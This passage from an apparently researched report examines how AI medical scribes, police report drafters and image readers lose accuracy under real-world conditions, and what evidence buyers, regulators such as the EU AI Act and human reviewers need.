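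In response, Google's team planned changes to the workflow around the model and held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites. They also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

It is harder to say whether such changes helped. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 Thai patients screened with a deep-learning system while specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, too early to test changes prompted by the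 published field study.

When a photograph could not be graded, the Scottish programme offered the patient a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope. But the programme had only recently begun to enter those results routinely in its central database, and 7.6% of the people screened had an ungradable image and no slit-lamp result on record.

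## Transcription in clinics and police work

Doctors and police officers increasingly use software to draft official accounts of conversations from audio. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and writes a structured medical note. Draft One, sold by the body-camera maker Axon, turns the sound from an officer's camera into a draft police report. These products have to work on busy wards and beside roads. Buyers needed evidence of how the products perform in such places before adopting them, but in the best-documented cases they had very little.

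### Two recordings for 20 scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of an AI scribe purchase. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved scribe suppliers, effective April 2025. To test accuracy, it gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals checked. The notes from all 20 approved suppliers contained errors.

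| Fault in the notes | Systems, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Invented information | 9 (45%) |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 (60%) |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 (85%) |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 (30%) |

The invented material included blood tests and a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. The false statement "no masses found" could have led a doctor to believe that someone had examined the patient for lumps.

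The audit doesn't attribute any of these errors to noise or poor sound. Twelve systems got a drug wrong on the same two recordings, which might mean that the name was difficult or that several suppliers use the same recogniser. The audit mentions no versions of the recordings with a noisier room, a more distant microphone or a different accent, so the systems were essentially tested on two conversations. It criticises the lack of evidence on accents. Supply Ontario had asked bidders to describe their controls against bias, but not to provide test results.

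Two recordings are also far too few to establish an error rate. Even if a scribe wrote two faultless notes, up to 78% of its notes could contain errors, at 95% confidence. The bidders also worked offline. They signed declarations that the notes were unedited, but the auditor pointed out that they could have processed the recordings several times. There is no evidence that any of them did, but it would have been an effective way to cheat, because a scribe that makes errors in half its notes has an 87.5% chance of producing at least one clean note in three attempts.

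Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, while a supplier's presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for any single criterion. The approved suppliers averaged 405 points, of which 12 were for accuracy, so a typical one would have passed with no points for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight in future purchases, but agreed to set minimum scores.

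Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Doctors had guidelines for such a review, but the scribes didn't require them to confirm they had done it. Supply Ontario has said only that it will look into whether future purchases can include mandatory confirmation.

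### Missing words and medical devices in England

In January 2026, NHS England urged health providers to adopt AI note-taking and published a register of the first 19 suppliers, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). The patient watchdog Healthwatch England has warned that AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, it was often patients who noticed the errors. One patient heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind conditions such as multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result, "null demyelination". The speech recogniser could have missed "null", or the model that wrote the note could have left it out, so the case isn't evidence about recording quality.

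Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England began its research after patients told their local branches about errors in their records. Healthwatch England then commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, 48% of whom were comfortable with a scribe at a routine appointment. The complaints show that errors happen but not how often, and the poll measured opinion, so England still lacks a published error rate that a buyer could use.

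Patients are also unlikely to look for a scribe's errors if they don't know the clinic used one. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) notes that NHS staff don't need opt-in consent, because the software supports direct care. Under official guidance, staff should still inform patients at the start of the session. One patient told the watchdog that they hadn't known a scribe was in use and would have shared less if they had.

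NHS guidance also leaves it unclear which scribes are medical devices. According to the Ontario audit, NHS England directed organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I devices with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* discusses device regulation but explicitly doesn't determine which products meet the definition. In UK law, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so software that only transcribes is less likely to qualify than software that proposes a diagnosis or treatment. This distinction is harder to apply to generative models, since some of the Ontario scribes produced treatment plans with steps that the doctor in the recording had never suggested.

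A buyer would learn little about a scribe's accuracy from its registration, since a registered scribe could still be untested on a noisy ward. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers of these devices generally declare compliance themselves. The Ontario audit describes registered scribes as "assessed for safety and compliance", which probably makes the process sound more demanding than it is.

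### Who said what on a body camera

Police forces had better warning of transcription errors. Before Axon launched Draft One, Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested speech recognition on body-camera footage of traffic stops. After further training, their recogniser had a word error rate of 12 to 13% on officers' speech and 44 to 49% on community members' speech. The officer wears the microphone, so distance may explain part of the gap, but the two groups may also differ in accent, emotion and choice of words.

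The overall error rate for a recorded traffic stop would hide most of the difference in accuracy between speakers. If an officer speaks 600 words with an error rate of 12.5% and a driver speaks 400 with an error rate of 46%, the transcript has 75 errors in the officer's words and 184 in the driver's. The overall rate is 26%, but 71% of the errors are in the driver's words.

At least one police chief had much weaker evidence. Asked about jargon, foreign languages and strong accents in an interview with the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, Chief Redfearn said that Axon had shown the department a video of an officer with a heavy southern accent, and that the software had got everything right. The chief added that there can be a problem with non-English speakers. The video was a single example chosen by the seller, and it featured an officer, the kind of speaker that Field and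 colleagues' recogniser handled best. The ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties group, had warned that garbled or unclear body-camera audio could compound the errors of the language model that writes the report. The prediction was reasonable, but the group had not measured the effect.

The largest recent test on real footage is Piza and Reid's *AI vs. human transcription* (2026). It compared AI transcripts with human-edited versions for 176 videos of 73 incidents, about 23 hours in all, from a large US police department. The AI transcripts captured much of the same wording but did noticeably worse at identifying speakers and matching them to their words, especially in complex encounters with several people. Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) adds that the software struggled when speakers took turns.

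Attributing words to the wrong speaker can change a case, because "I told him to put the knife down" is evidence for whoever said it. Piza and Reid conclude that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large collections of footage, but shouldn't replace human transcription where it matters who said what.

The result on wording may be somewhat too favourable. If the human editors worked from AI drafts, any mistake they overlooked would count as agreement. The similarity measures, such as word error rate, also give little weight to a missing "not". Videos of the same incident are not independent tests.

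An incident in Heber City, Utah, shows how a correct transcription can lead to a false report. According to Northeastern Global News, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing at the scene of a police encounter in January 2026. The software picked up the film's dialogue and wrote in the draft report that the officer had turned into a frog. A perfect transcript would also have included the dialogue, because it was on the recording. The error was to treat it as part of the encounter. This was easy to spot because the result was absurd, but dialogue from a crime drama might have put a believable threat in the report.

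### What a reviewer can catch

NHS England, like the Ontario minister, relies on people to find these errors. Its guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, requires users to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the patient's record. How well this check works depends on what the reviewer can compare the notes with.

| Error | Reviewer with only the text | Reviewer with the recording |
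| --- | --- | --- |
| An officer becomes a frog | Catches it | Catches it |
| "Null" is missing before a diagnosis | Probably misses it without the test result | Catches it, if someone said the word aloud |
| A plausible but wrong drug | Needs the prescription | Catches it, if the name is audible |
| A missing mental-health detail | Has nothing on the page to raise the question | Catches it only by listening to that passage |
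| Words credited to the wrong speaker | May notice if the conversation stops making sense | Usually catches it, especially with video |

A doctor or officer who was present can also check the draft against memory, which an outside checker cannot do. But memory becomes less reliable over a day of similar consultations, and reading a fluent draft first may influence what the person remembers.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case from Australia, which ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were no threats. A supervisor who read the draft without checking the footage would have had little reason to doubt it, since a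 threat fits well with a hidden gun.

*Automatic transcription in policing contexts* sorts wrongly transcribed words by whether they make sense in context, whether they change the meaning considerably, and how similar they sound to the right word. The worst errors for a reviewer are those that make sense in context but change the meaning considerably. An example is "hypertension" for "hypotension", because the two words sound alike but mean high and low blood pressure.

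Reviewers who check only the text therefore tend to leave plausible errors in place. Suppose 200 notes in 10,000 contain a serious error, half of them obvious and half plausible. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the plausible ones, 100 errors remain. Of these, 90 are plausible, and the next reader is likely to miss them too. The numbers are illustrative, but any review that catches obvious errors more often than plausible ones will increase the proportion of plausible errors among those that remain.

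Few studies have directly measured how well review works. The ACLU of Oregon quotes an account of a study in which 92 independent experts rated police reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. The experts rated the AI-assisted reports no better in overall quality and lower on accuracy. The estimated drop in accuracy ratings was about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.038). If the researchers tested five independent qualities and AI affected none of them, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one result that strong. The ratings also measure perceived accuracy rather than errors counted against the footage. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an officer's involvement makes AI drafts as accurate as ordinary reports.

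Reviewers may also become less careful with time. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, argues that an officer may check the first few drafts against notes and recordings, then relax after dozens that seem accurate. He offers no measurements, but the concern is plausible and applies equally to a doctor who signs notes all day. A mandatory sign-off, as the Ontario auditor recommends, would record that someone had confirmed a review, but not how carefully they had read the note or whether they had listened to any recording.

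Redfearn planned a stronger check, with monthly audits that compare reports with body-camera footage. Their value depends on how many reports the auditors examine. If 2% of reports contain a serious error, an audit of 20 reports has a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 reports.

Checking everything against the recording would catch more errors, but it takes time. Piza and Reid's videos average about eight minutes, and an incident often has several. The ACLU cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers using AI finished their reports no faster than those who wrote them the usual way, so AI may not free up any time for listening. It is more practical to replay only the passages behind the most important details, such as drug names, doses, negations, threats and admissions. This works only if the system keeps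 the recording and links each statement to the moment it came from. It also won't reveal a symptom or a denial that the draft left out, because omitted details have no link to the recording.

An employer could test its reviewers by planting errors in practice drafts. For example, it could give doctors 200 notes from simulated consultations, 50 of them with a changed drug, a missing negation or an omitted symptom, and count how many errors they find with and without the recording. Repeating the test after six months of use would show whether their attention had faded.

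## What rules require and what a record of fitness should contain

Supply Ontario tested 20 AI medical scribes on two recordings, so doctors could learn almost nothing from the results about how any of the scribes would perform on a noisy ward. The argument for requiring better evidence has four premises.

1. A system's accuracy depends on source conditions and pipeline configuration.
2. The ranking of competing systems can change with those conditions and settings.
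3. A buyer's conditions usually differ from those in the seller's test.
4. After a failure, nobody can tell whether the system was inside its tested range unless someone recorded the conditions and settings.

If all four are true, buyers need results for each condition before they choose a system, and operators need records of conditions and settings once they start using it.

The tests of images, documents and speech leave little doubt that accuracy depends on conditions. Rankings also change often enough to matter. TeleOCR, for example, ranked lower on photographed pages. Some buyers' conditions match the seller's test, as when a firm scans every page on a flatbed, but the firm can't know this unless the seller describes the test. The last premise follows from what "tested range" means, but it doesn't show that keeping records is always worthwhile.

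### One system, two accuracy figures

Suppose a system reads 95% of invoice totals correctly on good photographs and 70% on poor ones. If a share q of the photographs is poor, its overall accuracy in percent is

accuracy = 95 × (1 − q) + 70 × q = 95 − 25q

If a model reads the total correctly from 95% of good invoice photographs and 70% of poor ones, its overall accuracy would be 92.5% in an office where a tenth of the photographs are poor and 82.5% in one where half are. In 1,000 invoices, the first office would get 75 wrong totals and the second 175, with the same model and settings.

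Which system is better can also depend on the mix. Suppose a competitor, System B, reads 91% of totals correctly on good photographs and 84% on poor ones.

| Share of poor photographs | System A (%) | System B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| 22% | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 87.5 |

B is the better choice if more than about 22% of a buyer's photographs are poor. But a buyer who knows only the scores from the sellers' tests, 92.5% for A and 90.3% for B, would choose A.

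The same arithmetic shows why records matter once a system is in use. Suppose System A's accuracy drops from 92.5% to 87.5%. The share of poor photographs may have risen from 10% to 30%, or an update may have made the model 5 points worse on every kind of photograph. Either change alone would cause exactly this drop. Better photographs would fix the first problem but not the second, and the operator can't tell from the overall figure which problem they have.

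### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some of this evidence, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A program that reads CVs and ranks applicants would be high-risk, but an ordinary invoice reader would not. An AI medical scribe's status depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

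The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. The European Commission's online text sets out the relevant duties in *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 15*, *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Annex IV*.

| Part of the Act | Who must act | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 15 | Provider | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, with accuracy levels declared in the instructions |
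| Article 13 | Provider, for the deployer | Instructions that give the tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data |
| Annex IV | Provider, for the authorities | Software versions, any third-party models, dated and signed test reports, and changes over the system's life |
| Article 12 | Provider | Automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
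| Article 26 | Deployer | Relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls it; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collection and analysis of performance data after sale |

Blur and noise fall under the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both adversarial and non-adversarial factors in a model's input can cause unintended changes in its output. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in their environment, but it sets no minimum accuracy. A provider could therefore argue that 82.5% accuracy is appropriate for sorting letters, but could hardly argue the same for reading drug doses.

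Of these provisions, Article 13 comes closest to what a buyer needs. It requires the provider to name circumstances that may affect accuracy, but doesn't clearly require a separate figure for each. A provider might therefore write "95% accurate; results may be worse with poor photographs" and leave out the 25-point drop. Whether a regulator would accept this is unclear.

The logging rule, Article 12, is weaker. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs are for but does not mention input quality or pipeline settings. A log could plausibly comply without recording the size to which the system shrank each image.

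The deployer's duty depends on how much control it has over the input. A bank that runs its own upload portal controls how far the portal shrinks images of applicants' payslips, so it probably has to make sure the images remain suitable. It has less control over applicants' phones, although it could tell applicants how to take the picture or reject unreadable images.

None of these duties is enforceable yet for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervision, which made compliance harder than expected. The Commission must also publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first group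 of rules takes effect.

Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. The European Union's amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers of other systems therefore have some reason to leave an old design alone, even if a newer model would read bad photographs better.

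### Where general-purpose models escape

Most of these duties apply to a finished system with a high-risk purpose. A company that sells access to a general vision-language model has different, lighter duties. It must tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, including the format and maximum size of inputs. This could reveal some of the hidden size limits above which page images are shrunk without warning. But the company doesn't have to publish the model's accuracy on blurred invoices. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which is a different task from measuring everyday reading errors.

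A firm that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A start-up would do this if it adapted a general assistant to rank job applicants from photographed certificates. The European Union's text requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless that provider has clearly ruled out such a change. In that case, the start-up would have to obtain the evidence through its own testing.

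A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows that people who use AI purely for personal reasons have no deployer duties, and that open-source systems are generally exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

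### What voluntary guidance adds

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that general criteria are inherently hard to derive because the Act covers so many technologies and uses. It proposes common categories of information and a general principle for choosing the right level of accuracy, with more specific requirements for each field.

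Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more concrete than the Act. It advises providers to document:

- the expected input format, and the checks that lead the system to discard an input;
- how the system logs inputs, whether it accepts them or not;
- the minimum acceptable accuracy and robustness, and what happens if the system can't guarantee them;
- the date, data version, system version, results and signature for every test.

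AESIA gives the example of a system that wrongly denies aid to a family because the family's data are incomplete or unlike the system's training data. The provider should list this as a foreseeable failure. The same would apply if the system misread the income on a creased payslip and rejected the family as a result.

*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also calls for recorded robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions". The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. These documents could help a provider design its tests, but following them wouldn't by itself prove compliance with the Act.

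In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Under the framework, a system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific use, and reliable if it performs as required for a given time under given conditions. It recommends that organisations test in conditions similar to those of deployment and document the limits on applying the results elsewhere. These definitions and recommendations closely match the argument above.

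US rules for medical devices are stricter in some fields. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the inputs a device needs, but the agency's guidance isn't binding. A binding regulation covers software that diagnoses disease from photographs of the retina. The software's labelling must explain how to obtain good images and warn about factors that affect their quality. Nurses in clinics like those in Google's Thai trial would need the same information and an estimate of how many of their own photographs the software would reject.

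### Lessons from automated driving

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to function, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. One system's domain might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. When conditions approach the limits of the domain, the car prompts the driver to take over or, if it is more highly automated, brings itself to a safe stop.

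An invoice reader can also have a domain, such as flat, printed A4 invoices in English, photographed in even light. Defining the domain requires the seller to state the limits in advance, and the operator to decide how to detect inputs outside them and what to do with those inputs. Combinations of conditions also matter. A car that copes with rain alone and darkness alone may not cope with both together, and the same may be true of an invoice reader with blur and poor light.

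The analogy with cars is weaker in other respects. A carmaker chooses its cameras and where to fit them, while an invoice reader receives pictures from whatever phones people own. There is no agreed unit for legibility as there is for speed, and noise can cause a quality check to rate a blurred page as sharp. Inputs outside the domain will therefore sometimes get through. Unlike a car on a motorway, though, an invoice can wait until a clerk is free, so an accounts department can set a narrow domain and send everything else to a person. A telephone service has less freedom because the caller is waiting.

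A design domain describes only the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work, so it isn't evidence that the system works in them. If the domain is wider than the tested range, the seller is asking buyers to trust that the system also works in the untested conditions.

The closest term in the AI Act is "intended purpose". The definition in SpringLex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*, an online copy of the Act, includes "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Claiming in a brochure that a high-risk system can read "any photo from any phone" might therefore widen the purpose for which the system has to be accurate.

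### A one-page record for an invoice reader

The record below is for a fictional company, with made-up results that match the example above.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Read the total on supplier invoices for payment |
| Capture conditions | Printed A4 invoices in English, one page each, photographed by drivers with their own phones; page fills the frame; tilt up to 15 degrees |
| File route | Phone JPEG → upload portal → page image only; no text layer or OCR |
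| Resolution | Portal reduces the long edge to 2,048 pixels; image at the encoder 1,536 × 2,048; 3,072 visual tokens; 10-point type about 24 pixels high |
| Model version | Qwen3-VL-8B; checksums of the model files and image processor attached |
| Prompt | Version 12, full text attached; random word choice switched off |
| Result: good photographs | 570 of 600 totals exactly right: 95% (95% interval 93–96%) |
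| Result: blurred | 96 of 150: 64% (56–71%) |
| Result: dark | 114 of 150: 76% (69–82%) |
| Expected mix | 10% poor, from a sample of last month's invoices; overall accuracy 92.5% before rejections |
| Untested | Handwriting, folded pages, photographs of screens, other languages, several pages, blur and darkness together |
| Rejection rule | Ask for a retake if the sharpness or brightness score is below its limit; send a second failure to a clerk. In the test, the rule stopped 240 of 300 poor photographs and 30 of 600 good ones |
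| Date | Tested 21–25 September 2026; signed by the head of accounts |

The intervals assume that each photograph shows a different invoice. The attached test report should define "blurred" and "dark" by measurements, such as the sharpness score after resizing, because two people may disagree about which photographs are poor. The company might also want to list serious errors separately, such as totals wrong by more than £100.

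This page describes the test, but the operator also needs a short log entry for each invoice to find out whether it was inside the tested range. Each entry records the image size at the encoder, the visual token count, the sharpness and brightness scores, the model and prompt versions, and whether the rule accepted the picture. At 300 bytes each, a month's entries for 20,000 invoices would take up about 6 megabytes.

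Suppose the company finds a wrong payment in November, and the log shows that the portal reduced the picture to 1,024 pixels. Someone had lowered the limit to save money, which left 10-point type about 12 pixels high. The invoice was outside the tested range, and the company can restore the old limit or test the new one. If the log shows a sharp, bright picture and the tested settings, the error may be one of the 5% expected from the record. The company should then decide whether it can accept that rate. Without the log, it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

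### When to test again

Not every change needs a new test.

| Change | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| New model, image processor or prompt | Rerun the old test photographs and compare the answers one by one |
| New size limit, compression or file route | Do the same, starting from the original files |
| New kind of source, such as handwritten invoices | Collect and test a sample of it, then add the results |
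| More poor photographs of the kinds already tested | Recalculate the overall accuracy from the existing results |
| More rejections or corrections with no known cause | Check a sample of recent invoices by hand |
| A year without a test | Test a fresh sample from the field |

Rerunning the same photographs shows fairly precisely how much an update changes accuracy. If the update changes whether the answer is right on 6% of the 600 good photographs, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±2 points. If it does so on 12% of the 300 poor photographs, the interval is about ±4 points. AESIA also recommends comparing test results before and after each update, including the computing resources used.

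The rejection rate can give early warning of a problem even when the right answers are unknown. When 10% of photographs are poor, the rule in the record rejects 12.5% of all photographs (8% poor and 4.5% good). When 30% are poor, it rejects 27.5%. A sudden rise in the rejection rate therefore suggests that the photographs have become worse. If clerks make more corrections while the rejection rate stays steady, that points to a problem with the model or its settings.

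Some commercial providers change a service without clearly announcing it. An operator could send the service the same 100 invoices every week and look for changes in the answers or token counts. A few different answers may be random variation, but a consistent change would justify running the full test.

The AI Act makes some allowance for planned updates. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any changes the provider had planned by the first official assessment. This suits scheduled retraining better than a switch to a new commercial model whose behaviour nobody could have predicted.

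### Is all this testing necessary?

The number of possible combinations of conditions is a serious obstacle to testing. Five features, such as blur, light, tilt, compression and type size, make 1,024 combinations if each has four levels. Testing 300 invoices in each combination would take more than 300,000 in total. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that tests must suit a system's operating conditions, and that even minor changes in those conditions can call for very different evaluation procedures. This supports the case for local evidence but also shows how much testing it could require.

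Operators can test sixteen well-chosen combinations instead of all of them, which is enough for each pair of levels, such as strong blur and poor light, to occur together once. At 300 invoices per combination, the test would need 4,800 invoices. This design can miss problems that arise only when three kinds of damage coincide, so a field sample can still help find the combinations that are common in practice. Operators can put rare ones on the untested list. A small firm could start with 200 recent invoices and a note of what they included.

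Newer models sometimes degrade less, which weakens the case for testing each condition separately, but an improvement in one condition doesn't guarantee one in another. The newer versions of PaddleOCR-VL, for example, improved mainly on the kinds of page their developer had prepared them for. A seller whose model loses less than a point in all the buyer's conditions can show this in a few lines. The operator could then stop measuring the quality of each input, but should still record the model version and settings.

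Human review can't replace the record either, because reviewers tend to miss plausible errors. The record can make their work more effective by showing which inputs are more prone to error. In the example where 10% of the photographs are poor, every 1,000 invoices include 100 poor photographs, which account for 30 of the 75 wrong totals. A clerk with time to check 100 invoices would therefore see about 40% of the errors by choosing the poor photographs, compared with 10% by choosing at random. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A log should therefore also show who reviewed an answer and what they changed.

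### Trade secrets and private recordings

Sellers may object that their settings are trade secrets. The objection is reasonable for a carefully developed prompt or the details of a training method, but much weaker for an image size limit or a model's version number. A seller can keep the prompt private and publish its checksum, a short code calculated from the text. If the code changes, the buyer knows the prompt has changed and can repeat the test. But the buyer still can't run the prompt elsewhere or judge whether its wording is sensible.

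Under the AI Act, deployers receive the instructions required by Article 13, while authorities and assessment bodies receive the more detailed documentation in Annex IV. The amended text protects business secrets when companies in enforcement proceedings ask to see the AI Office's file, but the Office can still use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Secrecy therefore gives a provider little reason to withhold settings from a regulator.

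Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for medical consultations and police calls. A log of source conditions needn't contain the recording. An estimated SNR, the length of the pauses and the recogniser's version reveal little about what a patient said, although a time and a user number could still identify someone. Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, subject to data protection law.

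Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on managing AI risks (EDPS, 2025) uses deteriorating input quality as an example of how a system can produce inaccurate personal data, and covers data minimisation in a separate section. Both principles apply to a clinic that uses a scribe. The clinic could keep the noise measurements and settings for a year, ask a few patients for permission to use their recordings in tests, and delete the other recordings after a short period. That period should be long enough for patients to read and challenge their notes, because nobody can check whether the scribe left out a "null" once the recording is gone.
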